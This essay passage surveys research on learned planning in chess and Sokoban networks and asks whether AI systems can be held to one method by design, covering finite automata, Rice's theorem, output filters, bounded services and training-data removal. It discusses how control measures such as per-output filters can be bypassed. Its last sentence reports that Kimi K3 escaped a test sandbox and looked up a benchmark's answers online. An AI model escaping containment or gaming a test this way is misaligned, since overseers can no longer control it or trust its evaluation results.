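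They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board, chosen so that the change affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run. At layer 10, copying the values for the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, they set aside that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, and used the most influential remaining square in each puzzle. Copying its values lowered the odds by less, on average enough to turn 50% into about 37%.

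They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. It has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just the connection between those two destinations to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

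In a third experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal values. It predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so most of the information came from the trained network.

Together these results are strong evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one, at least in some hard positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. They chose puzzles that the network had solved and where look-ahead was likely, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games.

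Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh, though traces of the most distant moves were faint. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it considers both.

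The connection Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another component was more active when it did not. This is some evidence of specialised processes within a single game, though they could be variations on the same method.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, later retitled *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, and says the network reached grandmaster-level strength. But "without search" means only that no search program runs alongside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that the network resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to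 look ahead internally.

### When look-ahead loses

Look-ahead does not always determine the move that Leela's network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose at a given layer if the layers after it contributed nothing. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move, but the final output is the correct knight sacrifice.

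In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first partway through, but the final output is a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. Nearly half have solutions that end in checkmate.

To check whether look-ahead had failed in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and got similar results. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the connection between the two destinations still made the correct move less likely. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of forgotten puzzles this estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose.

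The more likely cause was a preference for safe play, which grew stronger in the later layers. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of the solution. Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the network's internal values to put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

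They also checked whether the training procedure had taught the network the wrong answers. On the forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network had probably never seen these positions in training. A preference for safety that works well in ordinary games seems to have carried over to rare positions where the best move is a sacrifice.

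This is the best evidence here that a narrow network can use more than one method. Look-ahead favours one move and a learned preference favours another, and weakening the preference often makes the network choose the first. However, Sandmann and colleagues don't know exactly how the network implements the preference, and they measured safety using formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match anything inside Leela. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran the causal experiments on only one.

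### Planning in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. Several groups have studied a type of network that learns Sokoban by trial and error. Its designers gave it neither a planning procedure nor a model of how its actions change the maze. The network runs its three layers three times before each action, which gives it some time to compute.

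In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a model-free agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them to count as planning. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of a maze, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When mapped, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns, the routes predicted its later actions better.

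They tested the third condition on levels with a short and a long route to the goal. They changed the agent's internal values so that its plan contained the long route instead of the short one. In the layer where this worked best, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts, and in a separate set of levels it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Changes based on random probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. So the agent clearly acts on these plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and comes mainly from examples where a route changed after proving blocked or unnecessarily poor.

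In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguished a plan, which they defined as a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. They found that the network's internal values predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead.

The agent also tended to walk in circles early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six turns before starting, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to walk in circles to get more time to compute. But the researchers found no values attached to competing plans, and concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not search.

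The following year, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the process to individual weights. The network stores planned movements in grids that match the layout of the maze. For example, one grid has high values on squares from which a box will move right. Planning then works roughly as follows:

1. The network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
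2. Certain weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. If two routes lead a box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left.

The researchers identified 59 grids that hold parts of the plan. Preventing these grids from carrying information over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. Part of the difference is due to the number of grids, but intervening on a random 37 of the 59 still lowered the share by 41.3%. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks that the researchers trained separately.

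They conclude that learned optimisers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described do exist. The network also has competing routes and a way to choose between them, which makes the process look more like search than it did in 2024. However, the network optimises something slightly different from the training reward. Each step lowers that reward by 0.1, but the values in the grids don't measure the length of a route. The agent tends to choose short routes because they join a box to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

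This agent comes much closer to using a single method than Leela's network does. Most of its success depends on one planning process, although some of the remaining grids seem to store rules of thumb for choosing the next move.

### Choosing a procedure from examples

Some small transformers can change their procedure depending on the input. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), Yu Bai and colleagues proved that one transformer with fixed weights can use several standard statistical methods and choose between them. It can apply several methods to some of the examples in its input, test them on the rest and use the one that predicts best. Or it can check the data first, for instance to see whether every answer is 0 or 1, and pick a method for that type of problem. Systems designed to select algorithms do much the same, but here a single network both selects the method and carries it out.

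One case involves data with different amounts of noise. Suppose a network has to estimate a number that is usually near zero from ten noisy measurements. If the variance of the noise is a hundredth of the number's variance, the best estimate is almost exactly the average of the measurements. If the variance of the noise is ten times the number's, the best estimate is half the average. One could call this two methods or a single formula with an adjustable setting. Switching between predicting a quantity and predicting a category is a clearer change of method.

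The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In experiments, trained transformers performed about as well as the method suited to each type of data. These results are evidence only about behaviour, because a network could match a method's predictions without carrying out the same steps.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a set of random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. The networks' predictions resembled a mixture of four procedures. These differed in whether they relied on processes from training or worked out the pattern from the current sequence, and in whether they used the frequencies of single symbols or of adjacent pairs. For example, after A, B, A, B, A, B, A, a procedure based on single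 symbols slightly favours A, which makes up four of the seven symbols, while one based on pairs predicts B, which has followed every earlier A.

The dominant procedure depended on the amount of training, the variety of the training data and the length of the sequence. A longer sequence could therefore change how the same network made its predictions.

Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues developed this further in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They found that the behaviour of such networks throughout training closely matches a weighted average of two ideal predictors, one that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. This explains the shifts well, but it makes the methods harder to count, because a weighted average of two predictors is itself a single predictor.

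### Planning or a bundle of heuristics?

A sceptic can accept most of these experiments and still doubt that the networks plan. Perhaps the networks contain a large collection of rules of thumb, and researchers call the result planning because that is what they were looking for. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues that found such a collection in networks that do arithmetic. To illustrate, one rule might establish that 65 + 75 ends in 0, and another that it lies between 135 and 144. Together they give 140 without either rule performing the addition.

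The chess results allow a similar explanation. Leela's network may have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually calls for a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move. It could then represent the rook move as part of a familiar pattern, without working out what happens after the sacrifice. Interfering with that representation would still make the sacrifice less likely. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

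This objection has less force against the Sokoban results, because Taufeeque and colleagues described how the parts combine. A weight that extends a route by one square is as simple as any heuristic, but many such weights, together with the ones that erase blocked routes, form a procedure for finding a way through the maze. Simple parts are therefore not evidence against planning if they work together in the right way. Deep Blue also searched using circuits that were individually simple.

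Unfamiliar problems are one way to test this. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess transformer with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very different from those in its training data. It still consistently chose legal moves and found good ones in unfamiliar puzzles. So it had learned more than a list of positions, but the test doesn't distinguish look-ahead from widely applicable heuristics.

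The Sokoban agent trained only on 10-by-10 mazes, including the outer walls. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of the network that turns its internal values into an action, so that it could attempt larger mazes. It solved some with three to four times the area of its training mazes. But in simple zigzag mazes, it succeeded only up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16, no matter how long it had to compute. An ordinary search program would solve these easily, so the agent's planning had a limited range.

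In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 maze. This is better evidence for their account than another successful probe would be, because strengthening their proposed mechanism for building routes let the network keep much longer routes in its plan.

A comparable test for chess would change what a future move leads to while keeping everything else a heuristic might respond to the same. Researchers could train a network on ordinary chess, edit only the part that represents how rooks move, and give it puzzles that depend on a later rook move. If the network works out the consequences of moves, its first move should change to suit the new rule, even in positions unlike any it has seen. If it relies on stored patterns, it should keep recommending sacrifices that no longer work. Cruz suggests a milder version that studies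 look-ahead in chess with slightly different rules.

Evidence that the network compares options would also help. To find it, researchers would need to locate the values the network assigns to two lines of play, swap them, and see whether its choice changes. Cruz's experiments with two good moves come close, but they interfere with the moves themselves, not with a separate estimate of how good each one is.

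Even if the sceptic is right, that does little to support the claim that narrow minds are fixed to one form of optimisation. A network that chooses its moves using thousands of separate heuristics uses many methods, at least on the most natural way of counting.

### How many methods does a narrow system have?

The number of methods a system uses depends on how finely one divides it. The claim that a specialised system uses only one is trivially true if running the whole program counts as one method, and obviously false if each weight in a network counts as a separate method because it does something slightly different. The claim therefore needs a level of division between these two.

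A reasonable test for whether a system uses more than one method is whether two of its processes sometimes favour different actions, and whether an experimenter can weaken one while the other keeps working. Deep Blue passes easily, since its engineers could have removed the opening book without changing the search. Leela's network probably passes too, though researchers still need to locate its preference for safe play more precisely. The Sokoban agent may not pass, and a program that plays noughts and crosses entirely from a stored table doesn't.

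All four are about equally narrow, so a narrow domain does not imply a single method. A wide domain doesn't imply many methods either, because AIXI uses the same weighted search in every environment.

A weaker version of the claim fits the trained networks better. They may have several methods, but they can't add new ones while they play. If pawns could move sideways, Leela's network would need new training to account for it, because its weights don't change during a game. General-purpose language models share this limit, since their weights normally stay fixed while they answer a question. But a language model that can write and run a program can use a method that its own network doesn't carry out.

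## Whether a system can be held to one method by design

A language model that can write and run programs would be a poor starting point for an engineer who wanted a system with a single method. The engineer could instead restrict the form in which the system stores its behaviour, write its algorithm by hand, confine it to one task, or leave certain subjects out of its training data. Only the first two act directly on the method, while the others mostly narrow the domain.

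### Tables and finite automata

A program that plays noughts and crosses from a stored table has only one method, looking up moves, as anyone can confirm by reading the code. But the moves in the table could have been chosen by other methods, such as an exhaustive search, a neural network or a person. A large enough table can also copy any policy for a limited number of turns, so being restricted to lookup limits the program's behaviour only because real tables have to be small.

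A finite automaton is slightly more capable. It has a fixed number of internal states, reads one symbol at a time, and moves to a new state that depends on the symbol and its current state. A turnstile is a simple example. A coin unlocks it, and a push lets one person through and locks it again.

Some easy tasks are beyond any finite automaton, such as accepting a string only if it consists of some As followed by the same number of Bs. An automaton with ten states can't be in a different state after each number of As from one to eleven, so at least two of those numbers must lead to the same state. If three As and seven As do, the automaton will treat whatever follows them in the same way. It will therefore either wrongly accept seven As followed by three Bs or wrongly reject three As followed by three Bs. Adding states only raises the number of As at which this happens. A short program can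 do the task by counting, so no finite automaton can run every program.

This proof is less useful for real machines than it seems. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a real computer has finite memory, so it is also a finite automaton. With M bits of memory it has 2^M states, or about 10^2408 for one kilobyte. A laptop therefore can't run every program either, but it can run a chess engine, a spreadsheet and a route planner. Being a finite automaton restricts a system in practice only if it has few states.

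Neural networks with a fixed number of layers have a different guarantee. Melo and colleagues note that such a network always finishes, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. But this doesn't determine what the network computes. Leela's chess network has a fixed number of layers, and training still produced look-ahead inside it.

### A chess program that searches in one way

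An engineer can also fix the method by writing the algorithm. Alpha-beta search, for example, chooses the same move as minimax but skips lines of play that can't affect the choice.

Suppose White is comparing two moves, and higher scores are better for White. Black has two replies to the first move, with scores of 5 and 3. Black would choose the reply that scores 3, so the move is worth 3. The first reply the program examines to the second move scores 2. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 2, and the program can drop it without examining Black's other replies.

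To do this at every depth, the program keeps two numbers. Alpha is the score White can already be sure of, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. In the example, alpha is 3 and beta falls to 2. The program abandons a position as soon as beta is no higher than alpha.

With 30 legal moves in every position, minimax has to score 810,000 positions (30⁴) to look four moves ahead. Alpha-beta needs to score only 1,799 if it happens to examine the best moves first, but must score all 810,000 if it examines moves in the worst order.

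A programmer can prove that alpha-beta returns the same value as minimax, whatever the scores are. If the program has no opening book or other additions, this search is its only way of choosing a move.

The proof assumes that something supplies the scores. In a simple program this is a formula, such as one point for a pawn, three for a knight and nine for a queen. Stockfish has used a small neural network for this since 2020. The proof still holds with a network, but nobody wrote the network's method by hand. The network might contain thousands of rules of thumb or do some look-ahead itself. If the search stops after four moves and the network detects a checkmate three moves further on, the program will act on a checkmate that its search never reached.

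The engineer can therefore guarantee the outer search but not the process inside the evaluation. Going back to a simple formula for the evaluation would restore the guarantee but weaken the system's play.

### Reading the method from the code

If nobody fixed the method in advance, an inspector might try to work it out from the finished program. The program's outputs aren't enough to identify it, because different methods can compute the same function. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives the example of mergesort and quicksort. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Quicksort picks one item, puts smaller items before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this on each side. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and their outputs match for every other list of numbers.

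Two methods for the same function can require vastly different amounts of computation. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) compares two ways of finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. With ten towns and a possible road between each pair, a brute-force program would compare 100 million road networks. An efficient one sorts the 45 possible roads by cost and keeps adding the cheapest that doesn't complete a loop. Both programs find a network with the same total cost, so only the running time or the code would show which one was used.

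Even with the code, the inspector needs to know which differences make something a different method. For example, the inspector would have to decide whether quicksort is still the same method if it picks the middle item as its pivot instead of the first. An earlier paper with the same title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), argues that no precise rule captures what people mean by "the same algorithm", because reasonable people disagree about such cases.

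Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, also limits what anyone can learn from code in general. It concerns properties of the function a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can examine a program's code and always decide correctly whether the program has the property.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the function that adds 1 to a number. Suppose someone had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it computes this function. The checker could then be put to another use:

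1. Take any program A, together with an input for it.
2. Write a program B that first runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then adds 1 to whatever number B received.
3. Give B to the checker.

If A eventually stops, B adds 1 to every number. If A runs forever, B never produces an output. The checker's result for B would therefore show whether A stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every program, which is known as the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

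*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that the theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, not a correct verdict on a particular one. For example, anyone can see that a one-line program adds 1. People often take the theorem to rule out more than it does.

Rice's theorem also doesn't cover properties of the steps a program takes. A footnote in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives the example of whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, which is easy to decide by running it for seven steps. A program's method also concerns the steps it takes, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to methods.

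The halting problem still limits what an inspector can determine. An inspector can find a particular alpha-beta routine in a program's code, but no general procedure can determine whether the program will ever call it. Suppose B runs A and then calls that routine instead of adding 1. A checker that could always tell whether a program will call the routine could also tell whether A stops, which no general procedure can do.

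These proofs assume unlimited memory. One could in principle check every state of a fixed, finite machine, but Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the worst cases are still computationally intractable. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way would take a much bigger computer, which would itself be unchecked.

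### Guarantees by construction

*Programs as Diagrams* (2022) describes two ways of responding to Rice's theorem: studying properties of the code instead of the function it computes, or accepting that no procedure will always reach a verdict. Designers of restricted programming languages take the first approach. If a language allows repetition only through loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in it stops, and nobody has to check each one. This is consistent with the halting problem because the language can't express arbitrary programs.

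Melo and colleagues want to build AI systems on the same principle. They would start with a few components that provably have a desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, although many other systems that have it will be impossible to prove correct.

One design adds a filter to any model that is certain to finish running. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default that the judge accepts. For example, a filter on a route planner could reject every route over a closed bridge and return "no route found". If the judge function is right, the system never returns an unacceptable output. The filter restricts only outputs, so the planner could change methods and the guarantee would still hold.

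Melo and colleagues also explain how running a model in a loop can break these guarantees. A language model always finishes computing one token, but an agent that runs the model repeatedly until it produces a stop signal may never finish. A cap on the number of repetitions solves this. The filter has a similar weakness because it checks one output at a time. A filter that blocks payments of $100 or more would still allow a thousand payments of $99.

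A system that rewrites its own code is harder to hold to any constraint. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a property that holds now will survive a system's next modification. He concludes that certification can last only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute, which he calls narrow.

That conclusion seems too strong if it covers systems designed to be checkable. A self-modifying planner could keep its bridge filter in memory it can't modify. Gumbau Mezquita counts such measures as sacrifices, for example of generality in how the system may change. But the sacrifice here is small, since the planner could still replace its entire method of finding routes.

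### One bounded task for each system

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, would limit the task each system does. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes that many AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything people want from a general agent. One service might translate, another might design aircraft parts, and others would develop and test new services. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

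Drexler's main example of a system with broad knowledge and a narrow job is a translator. Knowing history, chemistry and psychology may help it, but its task is still to turn one text into another. If developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, it should spend its computation on translating. Drexler therefore argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task tightens the limits on a system, because effort spent on anything else, such as planning world domination, is waste.

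He also expects abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", such as theorem-proving in a vision system. This is reasonable for a system that trains only on its own task. It fits language models less well, since a single model can now translate, summarise and write programs. A company could sell that model as a translation service, but its instructions and filters would impose the limit, and the model would keep its other abilities.

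In his proposal, Drexler defines services by what they do and deliberately leaves their implementation open, which he considers good software engineering. A translation service could use a phrase table, a neural network or both, and its developers could switch between them without telling the users.

Limiting each service does not limit the whole collection. Drexler accepts that stable, task-focused components can be combined into "fully general mechanisms", some of which could behave in unexpected and problematic ways, but he thinks developers could avoid such combinations more easily than they could confine a self-modifying agent. Some tasks are also hard to divide among services. A service that coordinates the others on a large project would need a broad understanding of their work and might have to plan over months, which would make it much like the general agent it was supposed to replace.

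The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues, partly on economic grounds, that competition would undermine a related limit, under which AI systems only give advice and humans carry it out. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the whole process. In high-frequency trading, a firm that required human approval would lose to one that didn't.

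The other part is about intelligence. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. The essay adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can decline to act whenever acting doesn't help. The essay acknowledges that this assumes the agent has learned when to decline.

These are good reasons to expect pressure towards agents, but they count less against Drexler than against a ban on all action, because his services can include agents with bounded tasks. For example, a trading agent could buy and sell without approval for one day, within a fixed budget, and then stop. The economic argument would count against him if firms gained a lot by also removing the budget and the deadline, which seems likely in some industries.

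### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a system out of a domain by not teaching it the subject. This might work because, as Drexler argues, information that is absent from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Inference can fill some gaps, but nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from physics alone, without knowing any language.

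In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to let anyone download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training to limit misuse. Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without these cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

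| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that the new model shares K3's base and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of task domains. This may explain the result, because exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing ideas about how it fails, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. The shared base may also have preserved any hacking knowledge K3 had.

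Leaving out training data should work much better for facts that nothing else implies than for skills. A model that has never seen a particular random password can't deduce it from other passwords, but skills overlap, so a capable model can rebuild a missing skill from related ones.

Even if the cuts had reduced the score to zero, they would have restricted the model's domain, not its method. The model would still produce its answers by the same internal process, whatever that is. Similarly, a model that had never read about chess could learn tree search from programs that play Go.

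### A route planner with an interpreter

A limit on a system's internal method matters much less once the system can run programs. A route planner is a good example because its own method can be so simple. Suppose its map has four junctions, with these travel times in minutes: Home to Mill 4, Home to Bridge 7, Mill to Bridge 2, Mill to Office 9 and Bridge to Office 3. It uses a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959:

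1. It starts at Home and settles the nearest junction, which is Mill, at 4 minutes.
2. Going through Mill brings Bridge down from 7 minutes to 6, and gives a first time of 13 for Office.
3. Bridge is now the nearest unsettled junction, and going through it brings Office down to 9.
4. Office is the only junction left, so the fastest route is Home, Mill, Bridge, Office.

The planner settles each junction at most once, so it always finishes. If no travel time is negative, its route is always the fastest. Both facts have simple proofs, and the code contains no other way of choosing a route.

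Suppose a driver has to visit ten addresses and wants the fastest order. The planner can find the time between any two addresses, but it can't compare the 3,628,800 possible orders. A user could get around this by drawing a different map, in which each junction represents the van's current address and the set of addresses it has visited. This map needs 5,120 junctions plus a start and a finish, and the fastest route across it gives the fastest order. The planner's method hasn't changed, but its domain has grown because the user found the right way to describe the problem.

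Next, an engineer adds an interpreter, a component that reads a program and carries out its instructions one at a time. The user no longer needs a special map. A short program can get the times between addresses from the planner and try every order, which takes less than four seconds at a million orders a second. Another program could sort the addresses by quicksort, and a third could play chess by alpha-beta search.

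The engineer wrote none of these methods into the planner. Its own code still contains only Dijkstra's method and the interpreter's loop, which fetches and carries out one instruction after another. But apart from its finite memory, the planner is now Turing-complete, so it can carry out any method that someone can write as a program. The proofs about routes still cover ordinary requests but not the output of a user's program, and Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for checking what every such program computes.

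So far the planner depends on its users for programs. If the engineer also adds a language model that can write them, the system can find methods for itself. If asked to play chess with pawns that step sideways, the model could write a program with the new rule and an alpha-beta search, run it, and report the move. Its network would need to understand the rule, write a correct program and recognise errors in the result, but it would not need to search or even play chess well. Its limits as a programmer would therefore replace most of the limits of its internal method. The model might also never use the interpreter, just as AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tries the other arm of the bandit.

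The engineer can restrict the interpreter, but the usual restrictions don't hold the system to one method. A time limit guarantees that every program stops. A language with only fixed-length loops does too, but a program can still try all 3,628,800 orders or search a chess position to a set depth. To exclude other methods, the engineer would have to shrink the language until it could do little more than request routes and add up their times, which would make the interpreter hardly worth having.

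Restricting what programs can access is often more practical. A program without live traffic data can't find out about an accident that happened five minutes ago, however good its method is. Engineers enforce such limits by running code in an isolated environment called a sandbox, and the limits hold only if the sandbox is secure. Constantin reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online.
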